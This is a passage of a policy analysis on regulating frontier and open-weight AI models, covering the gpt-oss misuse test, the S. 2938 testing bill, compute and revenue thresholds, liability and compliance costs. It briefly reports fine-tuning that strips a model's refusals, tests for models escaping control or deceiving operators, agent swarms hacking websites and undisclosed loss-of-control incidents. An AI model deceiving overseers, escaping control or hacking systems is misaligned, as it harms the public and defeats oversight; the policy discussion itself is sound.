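This shows that an open-weight model can pass a serious pre-release test. But gpt-oss passed because it wasn't capable enough to be dangerous by OpenAI's standard, and later models may be. By the time of the release, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High capability in biology. OpenAI could keep safeguards around that product, but an equally capable open model would have failed the test that gpt-oss passed. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if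 progress continued at a similar pace. A fixed limit on dangerous capability would therefore allow open models at first and later begin to block them.

OpenAI designed the test, ran most of it and decided what counted as a pass. An outside official might have asked for more. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was small and incomplete, their tools fairly simple and their results noisy. A better-prepared attacker might therefore get more out of the model. But they did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

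Alder could afford the computing for a test like this, since a budget of $1 million to $10 million is between 1 and 9 per cent of what it spent on training the model. Expertise is a bigger problem, because OpenAI relied on what it called its "field-leading training stack". A less experienced startup might miss a dangerous ability that OpenAI would have found, and its model would then pass when it should have failed. If the agency responded by requiring tests as good as OpenAI's, few other companies could comply. A public laboratory could run the test for every applicant, but then Alder would have to wait its turn.

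The result would also depend on whether the agency judged a model by its marginal risk or its absolute risk. Suppose it approves any open model that scores less than five points above the highest-scoring existing one on a test of dangerous abilities. If each new model gains three points, the highest score rises by 30 points over ten releases, and no model fails. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended looking at absolute risk as well. But an absolute limit could stop Alder from publishing a model that is no more dangerous than one anybody can already download. A startup could fairly object to that, particularly if the existing model came from a competitor.

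### Safeguards inside the weights

Since fine-tuning can undo a model's refusal training, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Wallace and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which, according to its subtitle, shows that filtering a model's initial training data makes its safeguards resistant to tampering. If filtering worked for frontier models, an open-weight developer could present it to an agency that wanted evidence of protection against misuse.

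The gpt-oss results are less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect of the cut, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without the cut, after removing both models' refusals. The two did about equally well on biology. The comparison tested only the halving of some of the data, so more thorough filtering might still work.

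Two other findings suggest that even better filtering would have limits. The altered model's gains in biology came mostly from no longer refusing requests and from using a web browser, which lets a model look up facts it never learned. In cybersecurity, the model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. Developers want to fix those weaknesses for every customer, but fixing them would also make the model a better attacker, and no filter can separate the two effects. Filtering may also remove knowledge that a biotechnology startup needs.

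Wallace and colleagues concluded that future open releases would probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. Until such methods are reliable, a law requiring developers to prove that nobody could misuse an altered copy would in effect ban the open release of the most capable models.

### Chinese models and a gate for American developers

By 2026 the argument was largely about China. Two years earlier, Andreessen Horowitz had told Wiener that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with the best American models, and that this was the worst time to burden developers. Ben Horowitz returned to the subject on an a16z podcast in July 2026 (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini 2026, *Ben Horowitz*), during what the firm called a growing push to restrict open models. He argued that open source was critical for security, innovation and competition, and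 discussed what would happen if a handful of AI companies dominated.

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Freedom Bunker's (2026) summary of a Reuters report. Reuters said that officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but the government had not adopted the idea. Two members of Congress had also written to Airbnb and other companies about their use of these models.

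On the All-In podcast, the investor David Friedberg warned of tyranny and said that restricting or labelling software would create "a regulated monopoly for the closed source products". He said government should punish harmful uses instead, which is also a16z's principle. But a disclosure rule doesn't let an official block anything. His co-host Chamath Palihapitiya, also an investor, thought a notice on a company's website would achieve nothing, which is hard to reconcile with Friedberg's warning.

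Palihapitiya also asked why the only good open models were Chinese. Friedberg answered that American companies had found it easier to raise money by keeping their models private. If so, investors' preferences have reduced the supply of American open models even without a licensing law.

Requiring approval only from American developers would reduce risk only until a foreign developer published an equally capable open model. An attacker can choose any published model, so the danger depends on the most capable one available, whoever made it. Suppose the best American open model would score 60 on a test of dangerous abilities, and the best Chinese one scores 57. Blocking the American model keeps the highest available score at 57 until a Chinese developer publishes a model that scores 60. If that takes three months, the rule has delayed the added risk by three months. If the Chinese model already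 scores 60, the rule doesn't reduce the risk, and startups that wanted the American model will probably use the Chinese one.

The main argument against a release requirement for open-weight models is that the risks would persist whatever the United States did if other capable countries published their own weights, as NTIA noted in 2024. American startups would also come to depend on models from a rival country. Jason Calacanis, another of the All-In hosts, dismissed that concern because companies run the models on their own servers. Doing so protects them from being cut off, but it doesn't show that the models are free of hidden flaws.

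Supporters of a rule can reply that a few months are valuable if defenders use them, for example to repair vulnerable software. They can also argue that foreign developers learn from American ones. NTIA reported the view that withholding advanced weights could make it harder for "countries of concern" to build on them. A government could also apply the rule to foreign models by barring American websites and data centres from carrying unapproved weights. Startups would obey and lose access to the models, while criminals could still get the weights through file-sharing networks.

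How much good a release rule limited to American developers would do depends on how far their models are ahead of Chinese ones. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models on its own biology tests, and all three were Chinese. On SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss scored only about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing, and nobody had fine-tuned R1 to match. Blocking gpt-oss in August 2025 would therefore have kept very little from an attacker. The rule would do the most good if an American developer wanted to publish a model well ahead of any Chinese one, but startups would also want that model most.

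## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme and would bar them from releasing a model if they didn't. Unlike the senators' 2023 framework, it would not require developers to have a licence. It also sets no test that a model has to pass.

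Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Engine don't appear to have taken a public position on S. 2938 by name. Andreessen Horowitz came closest, publishing a paper on thresholds four months before the bill and a plan for federal legislation about three months after it. Making the startup case against the bill therefore means applying general arguments to its text, and some fit much better than others.

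### What a developer would have to do

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the Secretary of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up a programme for testing AI models. Its staff would run standardised and classified tests, including attempts by skilled attackers to break a model's safeguards. They would estimate how likely the model is to escape human control, deceive its operators, help a foreign adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure, and then give the developer a formal report.

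- The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no exemption based on revenue or training cost.
- On request, a developer must hand over the model's code, training data and weights, along with details of its design and training.
- To "deploy" a model means to release it, sell it or give anyone outside the company access to it. The definition expressly includes an open-source release.
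- Anyone who breaks these rules pays at least $1 million for each day of the violation.
- The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

Larch, the imaginary company with $40 million in annual revenue, has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. If the government's tests in February showed that the model could help someone attack a power grid, nothing in the bill would let the Secretary refuse the release for that reason. Larch would receive a report on the results and could still release the model on 1 March.

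The bill doesn't define "participate", so it's unclear whether Larch could keep to that date. Larch can release on time if participating means only registering and handing over the files. If it means waiting for the report, Larch could wait indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't treat silence as consent. The Secretary could also keep asking for more material, and Larch would arguably be in breach until it had answered every request. An official who wanted to block a model could use these clauses much like a power of pre-approval. *Review* (2025), from the independent blog Chemical Facility Security News, similarly called the disclosure duty and its penalty together "a de facto regulatory scheme".

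The ban and the programme also don't quite cover the same period. The ban has no starting date, so it would presumably apply from enactment, up to 90 days before the programme existed. The seven-year limit ends the programme but does not expressly end the ban. A court would probably not fine a company for failing to join a programme that didn't exist, but a startup's lawyers would want written assurance of that.

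### The startup arguments, clause by clause

The definition of a developer is the clause most likely to affect small companies. It includes anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce, but the bill doesn't define how much change is substantial. Suppose a health startup downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, fine-tunes it for $5,000 and sells the result to clinics. The model exceeds the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the startup may well be a covered developer. It would not have been one under SB 1047, which counted fine-tuning only if it used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and, in the final version, cost more than $10 million. Under S. 2938, the Secretary could also ask the startup for the original training data, which it wouldn't have.

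A court might decide that $5,000 of fine-tuning isn't a substantial modification, but a startup relying on that would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day. The average seed-stage startup spends about $660,000 a year. The Act therefore may not be limited to a handful of giant companies, as frontier laws are usually said to be. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that sets a minimum for modifications.

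The fine is also harder on small developers. Larch would lose a year's revenue in 40 days, while a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under half an hour. A judge could fine the larger company more, but could not fine Larch less than $1 million a day. SB 1047's penalties, by contrast, depended on what the model cost to develop.

Delay could do more damage than either, since the startup in the earlier model of market entry could cover the compliance cost but could not survive the six-month wait. S. 2938 provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) pointed out, so the department would have to pay for testers and computers from its existing budget. If five developers submitted models at once and the department could test one a month, the last would wait five months. The bill doesn't specify the order of testing.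 A 60-day limit, after which the developer could release the model anyway, would answer most of this objection, though some models would go untested if the department fell behind.

Handing over the weights is a different burden for a company like Larch, because they may be most of what it owns. The bill provides for classified testing but doesn't specify where the department may keep the weights, how it must guard them or when it must delete them. The department could end up with copies of every American frontier model, which would make it an obvious target for spies. OpenAI and Google would run the same risk, but a company with many products would survive a leak more easily than a company with one.

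The open-weight argument is weaker against this bill than it was against the early drafts of SB 1047. S. 2938 would treat publishing the weights as deployment, but it wouldn't require the developer to recall copies, monitor users or prove that nobody could misuse an altered version. An open-weight developer could hand over its weights, take part in the tests and then publish. Slow tests would delay access for startups that want to build on the model, but wouldn't prevent it.

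Vague wording also matters less in S. 2938 than it did in California. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. That breadth would be alarming in a liability law, but here it only affects what the programme collects data about.

The Secretary may propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Incumbents therefore could not extend the bill to smaller rivals just by lobbying an agency to lower the threshold. The same requirement would make it hard to raise the threshold quickly when cheaper computing brought smaller companies above it.

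A company would have little reason to capture a programme that cannot formally reject its competitors. It would gain more from influencing the plan for permanent oversight that the Secretary must send Congress within 360 days and update every year. The plan must recommend licensing requirements, among other things, and the programme must also propose options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. Chemical Facility Security News overstated the case in calling the scheme "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort", because Congress would first have to pass another law. But investors have good grounds for reading S. 2938 as a step towards licensing.

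### What 10^26 operations cost

Apart from companies that modify other people's models, the bill's reach depends on who can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The cost of the computing is

training cost = (total operations ÷ effective operations per chip-hour) × price of a chip-hour

Effective operations are the ones a chip completes. A chip completes far fewer than its advertised maximum because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. Suppose a chip completes 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, and rents for $2 an hour. A run at the threshold then takes about 69.4 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. With 50,000 chips, it would last 58 days. Larch's model, at three times the threshold, would have cost about $417 million.

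Rental prices vary with the chip and the contract, and a faster chip can cost less overall even at a higher hourly price. The table shows what a run at the threshold would cost under different assumptions, which are illustrative and not market quotes.

| Effective operations per second | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 | $4 | $278 million |
| 4 × 10^14 | $2 | $139 million |
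| 8 × 10^14 | $2 | $69 million |
| 1.6 × 10^15 | $4 | $69 million |
| 1.6 × 10^15 | $2 | $35 million |

A training run at the threshold would cost about $12 million by the end of the programme if the cost of an operation halved every two years, or $1.1 million if it halved every year. So a16z is right that a fixed computing threshold reaches smaller firms over time, although this would stop when the programme ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An average seed-stage startup would take more than eighteen years to spend $12 million, but a company that had raised one good round of investment could afford the run.

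The threshold could also become too high. If developers learn to get the same abilities from fewer operations, a model that falls below 10^26 in 2030 might be more dangerous than a covered model is today.

The exact number of developers above the threshold is unknown because companies rarely publish how many operations they used. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on a separate Senate draft, which named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. Meta and xAI also train very large models, so a reasonable guess is five American developers, plus any foreign ones that offer such models in the United States. None of them is a small company. Far more companies may modify these developers' models, and the bill's wording does not make clear how many of those it covers.

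### A revenue threshold instead

a16z would rather use revenue. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that measures of training can't separate small developers from large ones, because both are trying to build powerful models.

Their main argument against computing thresholds is that the thresholds go out of date. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than 1 billion parameters, which two years later would have covered most commercial models. The example is a bit unfair, since that threshold was based on a model's size, not the computing used to train it, and was low even in 2023. But the same criticism applies to S. 2938, particularly since only Congress could change its threshold.

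Appenzeller and Perault's more original objection to cost-based thresholds is that developers increasingly build on one another's work. If one developer spends $10 million refining a model that cost another developer $40 million, it is unclear whether the result is a $10 million model or a $50 million one. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's output, makes the problem worse. For one small model that DeepSeek made from its own work and Meta's Llama, they estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000 and all the research behind it cost close to $1 billion.

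No sensible law would count the $1 billion, and SB 1047 counted only the computing cost of training the model. But S. 2938 has a similar problem because it covers any system "trained using" more than 10^26 operations without saying whether a distilled model's total includes the operations used to train the larger one.

By contrast, a company knows its own revenue, and one with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors. Choosing the threshold is difficult. Appenzeller and Perault consider a Colorado proposal of $5 million too low because startups would exceed it soon after they began selling. They suggest the $550 billion cutoff from an earlier bill on dominant platforms, and say a $100 billion threshold proposed in Texas would probably also separate large companies from small ones. If applied to revenue, the last two figures would both exempt a developer selling $50 billion of AI a year.

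Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Larch has hardly any revenue, but its model used three times the threshold amount of computing. A company that gives away its model's weights may earn nothing from them. The next table compares the tests for four imaginary companies.

| Company | More than 10^26 operations? | More than $100 million in training cost? | More than $500 million in revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|
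| Larch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Health startup that fine-tunes a very large open model | Yes, if the original training counts | Only if the original training counts | No |
| Large AI developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supermarket chain that trains a small model to plan deliveries | No | No | Yes |

Only the large AI developer meets both the computing and revenue tests. Adding a $500 million revenue minimum to S. 2938 would therefore exempt Larch and the health startup, and would probably still cover all the companies that lead the field now. But a well-funded newcomer could release a dangerous model before it had sold anything, a problem that the tiered thresholds of the later FRONTIER Act are meant to reduce.

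### Regulate use, not development

a16z prefers revenue partly because it measures how a company does in the market, which fits the firm's wider principle of regulating use, not development. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published in December 2025, turns the principle into nine proposals. The first would make explicit that fraud, discrimination and deception remain illegal when people use AI to commit them. The Justice Department and other agencies would look for gaps in existing law, and Congress would pay for the staff and technical experts they need to bring cases.

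a16z's roadmap allows for more government testing than the slogan suggests. It proposes a technical federal office to test models for capabilities that threaten national security, such as help with biological attacks or an ability to evade human control. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would test for much the same things. But a16z doesn't propose requiring developers to submit their models or delay a release, and it doesn't explain how the office would test an unreleased model if the developer refused. The firm also wants Congress, rather than the states, to take the lead in regulating model development, so it evidently accepts some regulation of development.

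It would require much less disclosure. Developers of the more powerful base models would publish who built the model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, and its intended uses, languages and terms of use. They wouldn't have to reveal weights or trade secrets. Larch could prepare this disclosure in an afternoon. A hospital could learn from it whether the model supports Spanish, but not whether criminals could use the model to attack the hospital's network.

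One objection to relying on punishment is that it comes after the harm. Perault has answered that most law works that way. A better reply is that people who expect punishment take more care beforehand. Hawley himself made this argument at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, predicting that AI companies would "pay a little bit more attention to the development and training of these models" if they knew they would be liable for what their agents did (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

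The following week he and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill along those lines, described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. It would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and to developers who leave out reasonable safeguards when they know, or have reason to know, that their agent can hack. The rule for developers departs from a16z's principle because a court would have to judge how they built the agent.

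How well liability deters a company depends on the company's assets. Suppose a safety measure costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand. It prevents $10 million of expected damage, five times its cost. A developer with assets of $10 billion or more would buy it to protect itself. If Larch had only $150 million, it could lose no more than that in a disaster, so the measure would save it an expected $150,000 and it would have no financial reason to spend the $2 million.

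Rogers found the same weakness among small makers of medical devices. Insurance would help, and so would prison terms, since a founder can go to prison however little the company owns. Still, liability deters startups less than it deters other developers, which is a problem for a firm that recommends it on their behalf.

For cyberattacks, a16z also replies that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. But the same part of the roadmap warns that AI will let people with minimal skills attack critical infrastructure. Both statements can be true only if defenders improve at least as fast as attackers, and a small hospital with old computers may not. The argument is even harder to apply to biology, where defenders may need months to develop and distribute a vaccine.

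A law against harmful use also needs a user to punish. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 about "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites. If an agent does this without instructions, the only people to hold responsible are those who built it or were running it. Courts could treat a developer that runs its own agent as the user, but they would then have to examine how the developer trained and contained the agent, which is very close to regulating development.

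### The supporters' case

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, published a fuller defence of S. 2938 than most. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) gives the personal views of a member of MIRI's governance team. It argues mainly that officials can't respond sensibly to systems they know nothing about. Disclosure before deployment would give them that knowledge, and the yearly plan would give Congress a reason to act on it. It also approves of the bill's attention to catastrophic risks and its willingness to consider nationalisation.

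The post admits that the bill has no plan for superintelligence developed abroad and does not require developers to disclose a system before they begin training it or use it internally. The bill does count anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" as a developer, so the Secretary might be able to ask questions early. But the ban applies only when a developer gives outsiders access.

A ban on deployment does not address an agent that escapes during its developer's own tests, and the events of 2026 made that gap look more serious. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies told Senate leaders on 16 September that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

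The MIRI post supports S. 2938 partly because the bill would set a precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary". A startup investor may worry that modest duties on developers will lead to heavier ones, and this argument would confirm that fear.

Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill without criticism when the senators introduced it. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that if Silicon Valley is right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress has to get serious about oversight. MacKenzie's announcement, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, said the bill would require developers to submit systems for testing before deployment. That reading is natural but firmer than the text, which doesn't specify how much participation by a developer is enough. By 2026 the group was asking for binding government safety standards and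 mandatory independent audits. S. 2938 contains no such standards and calls for independent assessments only "to the extent feasible".

Neither endorsement discusses what the bill would cost a small developer. Supporters could have conceded the points about deadlines and modified models without weakening their case, since amending the bill to address them would not exempt the companies that worry supporters most.

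### Where the bill stands

S. 2938 has hardly moved since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, which is still the latest action listed by the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sits on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Her own draft AI legislation, released the same month, includes an Energy Department programme with the same name as the one in S. 2938, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn. Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacked that draft partly because it would have the department study nationalisation, an idea also in S. 2938.

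Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote in September 2026, but the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was negotiating a different bill, and House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House wouldn't act before the November election. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

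Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes any law uncertain. In early December there was still no clear agreement on what a federal law should contain, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. If Congress doesn't pass S. 2938 before the new members take their seats in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

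## The cost of complying with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

While S. 2938 sat in committee, California and New York each passed a law on frontier models. Neither law requires a licence or official approval before a release, so they aren't evidence of what licensing would cost. But opponents predicted that even these lighter laws would crush startups, and that prediction can be checked against the final texts.

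### What the two laws require

Governor Newsom signed California's law on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), and most of its duties have applied since 1 January 2026. Under the first of its two tiers, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the kinds of output the model produces, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer, according to the National Law Review.

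Additional, heavier duties fall on large developers, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) defines as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments and report major incidents privately to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

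Larch, the imaginary company with a very large model and $40 million in revenue, would have to publish the transparency report but not the safety framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes both states' laws as not applying to small developers. This description is accurate for almost every startup but slightly too strong for a company like Larch.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used a different threshold, covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. It would therefore have covered a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which Safe Superintelligence is thought to be. It also barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests found an unreasonable risk of critical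 harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025. A 2026 amendment replaced the computing-based definition of a large developer with a revenue-based one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the threshold is $500 million in both states. RAISE applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities' academic research. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the legal-news site Mondaq reported in April 2026.

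RAISE gives officials more to do than SB 53 does. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will monitor compliance and can write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The firm, writing before the amendment, also listed a yearly independent audit, which SB 53 does not require, among the duties.

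Few companies come near these thresholds. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about an earlier draft of the bill, named only OpenAI and xAI as developers publicly known to have used 10^26 operations. That draft's revenue threshold was $100 million, a fifth of the final figure.

### What opponents said the laws would cost

The American Innovators Network, a coalition that includes a16z and Y Combinator, urged Hochul to veto RAISE on a campaign page titled *Protect New York's Tech Economy*. The page warned that the $100 million threshold counted costs over a company's whole life, along with all its research, and concluded, "So every startup will eventually be covered." An average seed-stage startup with a total budget of $660,000 a year would take about 150 years to spend $100 million.

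The page's objection about small models distilled from larger ones was stronger. RAISE covered some that cost only $5 million to produce, which a startup could afford after one good funding round. But according to Transformer, the developer also had to have spent $100 million on training to be covered. The change to a revenue threshold largely resolved both complaints. The coalition did not estimate in dollars what the law would cost anyone.

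The coalition's criticism became much milder after Hochul signed RAISE. In the American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, its director said that the network shared the law's intent and appreciated amendments that recognised "the unique needs of Little Tech". She still objected that RAISE added to a patchwork of state rules "for small developers to navigate". But RAISE requires little of developers with less than $500 million in revenue, so her objection concerns other state laws.

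Andreessen Horowitz argues in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* that a patchwork of state laws is harder on startups, which have to take engineers away from their product when a state law changes, while large platforms can assign spare ones. This is plausible, but the firm has not quantified the burden. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complain in *The Evidence Gap* that judges who must weigh a state AI law's costs against its benefits almost never have systematic data on either.

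They propose that legislatures publish a cost estimate with every AI bill, that officials review the actual costs every six to twelve months, and that companies report their spending anonymously through a federal website. These are good ideas, and they would help supporters of cheap laws as much as opponents of expensive ones. Proposing them also amounts to admitting that nobody had measured the burden the firm had been warning about for two years.

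Other groups do quote numbers, including Engine in *The newest attempt at a federal privacy framework and what it means* and *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness*. Fortune's opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) collects several more. In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, Rinehart (2025) asked four AI models to estimate the cost of a California bill called AB 1018. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites Germany's statistical office.

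| Figure | Quoted by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $300,000 or more, plus $15,000 to $60,000 or more for each extra state | Engine | State privacy laws, from a 2023 report |
| Tens of thousands of dollars at first, with ongoing costs | Engine | Rules on AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like |
| Nearly $16,000 a year | Fortune | California's privacy and cybersecurity rules, for a small business |
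| $344,000 per project | Fortune | One self-driving vehicle company's deployments |
| 17 per cent of AI spending | Fortune | High-risk systems under the draft EU AI Act |
| $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years | Rinehart | AB 1018, on automated decisions |
| About $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year | *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* | One high-risk system under the EU AI Act |

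No figure in the table measures the cost of complying with SB 53, RAISE or any other frontier law. The privacy costs are still serious for startups. By Engine's numbers, a startup selling in all twenty states with comprehensive privacy laws could spend between $385,000 and $1.44 million on compliance, which is seven months to more than two years of an average seed-stage budget. That is a good argument for one federal privacy law, but not for blocking SB 53, because blocking it would save a startup of that size nothing on compliance.

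The most striking case in the Fortune article is PerceptIn, a self-driving company that budgeted $10,000 for compliance, paid more than $344,000 per deployment project, and later closed. The article presents this as the cost of navigating American AI regulation. But *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) describes PerceptIn deploying vehicles across the United States, Europe and Asia. In China, the company had to invent its own testing plan to get approval because no relevant rules existed. Its ordinary compliance budget covered items such as a safety driver and a waterproof camera. California and New York passed their frontier laws more than two years after the paper appeared.

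PerceptIn's trouble is relevant to pre-approval because the company, like Stern's device makers, couldn't find out in advance what evidence officials wanted. SB 53 and RAISE avoid this problem by not requiring permission.

The same article cites researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School, who calculated that a 200 per cent rise in fixed compliance costs would cut a startup's operating margin from 13 per cent to minus 7 per cent. A 200 per cent rise adds twice the original cost, so if nothing else changes, a 20-point loss of margin means the startup was already spending 10 per cent of its revenue on compliance. If it had been spending 1 per cent, its margin would fall only to 11 per cent. An exempt startup wouldn't face the rise at all.

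### How Europe's estimates went wrong in translation

The 17 per cent figure is the most widely repeated. It comes from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried out with two partners for the European Commission in late 2020. Mueller used the figure in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, and headlines repeated the €31 billion total. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

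They objected mainly that the 17 per cent applied only to high-risk systems, such as software that grades students, which they had assumed would make up about 10 per cent of AI systems. They also objected that it applied in full only to a company that didn't already meet any of the requirements. Most companies check that their product is accurate, for instance, and would do so without a law.

Suppose a company spends €10 million on ten equally expensive AI systems, one of which is high-risk. The Act costs it €1.7 million on the Center's reading but at most €170,000 on the authors' reading, and less if the company already does some of the required work. By the same reasoning, the €31 billion total falls to about €3 billion, before subtracting the cost of work companies already do.

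Mueller's other figure was a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product. CEPS had estimated that it would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Its researchers suspected the Center had added the highest setup estimate to the annual maintenance cost. They agreed that such costs matter to a small company, but a company that already has a quality management system doesn't pay to set one up again, and complying costs less for a second product than for the first.

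American writers make another mistake when they apply the 17 per cent figure to state AI laws. Europe's high-risk rules depend on how an AI system is used, whatever its size, while SB 53 and RAISE depend on the computing used to train a model and on the developer's revenue. A school grading tool could be high-risk in Europe but fall far outside both state laws, and a frontier model could fall under both state laws without being high-risk in Europe. The European rules behind the high cost estimates are closer than SB 53 to a16z's principle of regulating use.

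### Estimates for frontier developers

The closest official American estimate is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The rule would have required developers of the most advanced models and owners of very large computing clusters to answer questions every quarter. The department expected the survey to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies.

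Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the 5,000 hours among 15 companies, the maximum number that would have to report, and got 333 hours each. If only five had to report, each would need 1,000 hours. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers, each company's yearly cost would be about $34,000 with 15 companies or $101,000 with five.

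Three industry groups called the department's estimate far too low. The highest figure Rinehart reports is $815,500 a year, from the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company, who had no obvious experience of frontier reporting. Even that is 0.6 per cent of the $139 million that a training run at the threshold might cost. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours needed in the first year, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140. He admits that all such estimates are "heroic". His broader warning is fair, because agencies often guess at paperwork costs and seldom check afterwards.

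The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for frontier models. The group, which favours strict rules, costed the European Parliament's draft for general-purpose models, the most demanding version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it estimated that internal testing would cost about €362,500, assuming five extra staff working for three months at San Francisco salaries. Outside evaluation added €101,162, and documentation and quality management added €360,000.

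The group assumed that testing takes longer as models become more capable. At 10^26 operations, the five staff would need 5.33 months, and the total cost would be about €1.4 million. That is 0.07 per cent of the group's figure for investment in such a model, compared with 1.34 per cent at 10^24 operations. The share is nearly twenty times as large for the smaller model, which matches the entrenchment argument's prediction for a rule without a threshold.

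However, the 0.07 per cent figure understates the burden. The Future Society divided by almost €2 billion because it assumed that a developer buys all its own chips and other hardware. A company that rents its computers might spend about $139 million on the training run, and the same compliance work would cost a little over 1 per cent of that. The estimate also leaves out the cost of a delayed release, which a licence might cause but SB 53 doesn't.

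Several researchers think the extra cost of the state laws is even lower, because large developers were already doing much of what the laws require. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* makes a similar point about the state bills that passed, and notes that the stricter ones failed. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it became law, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

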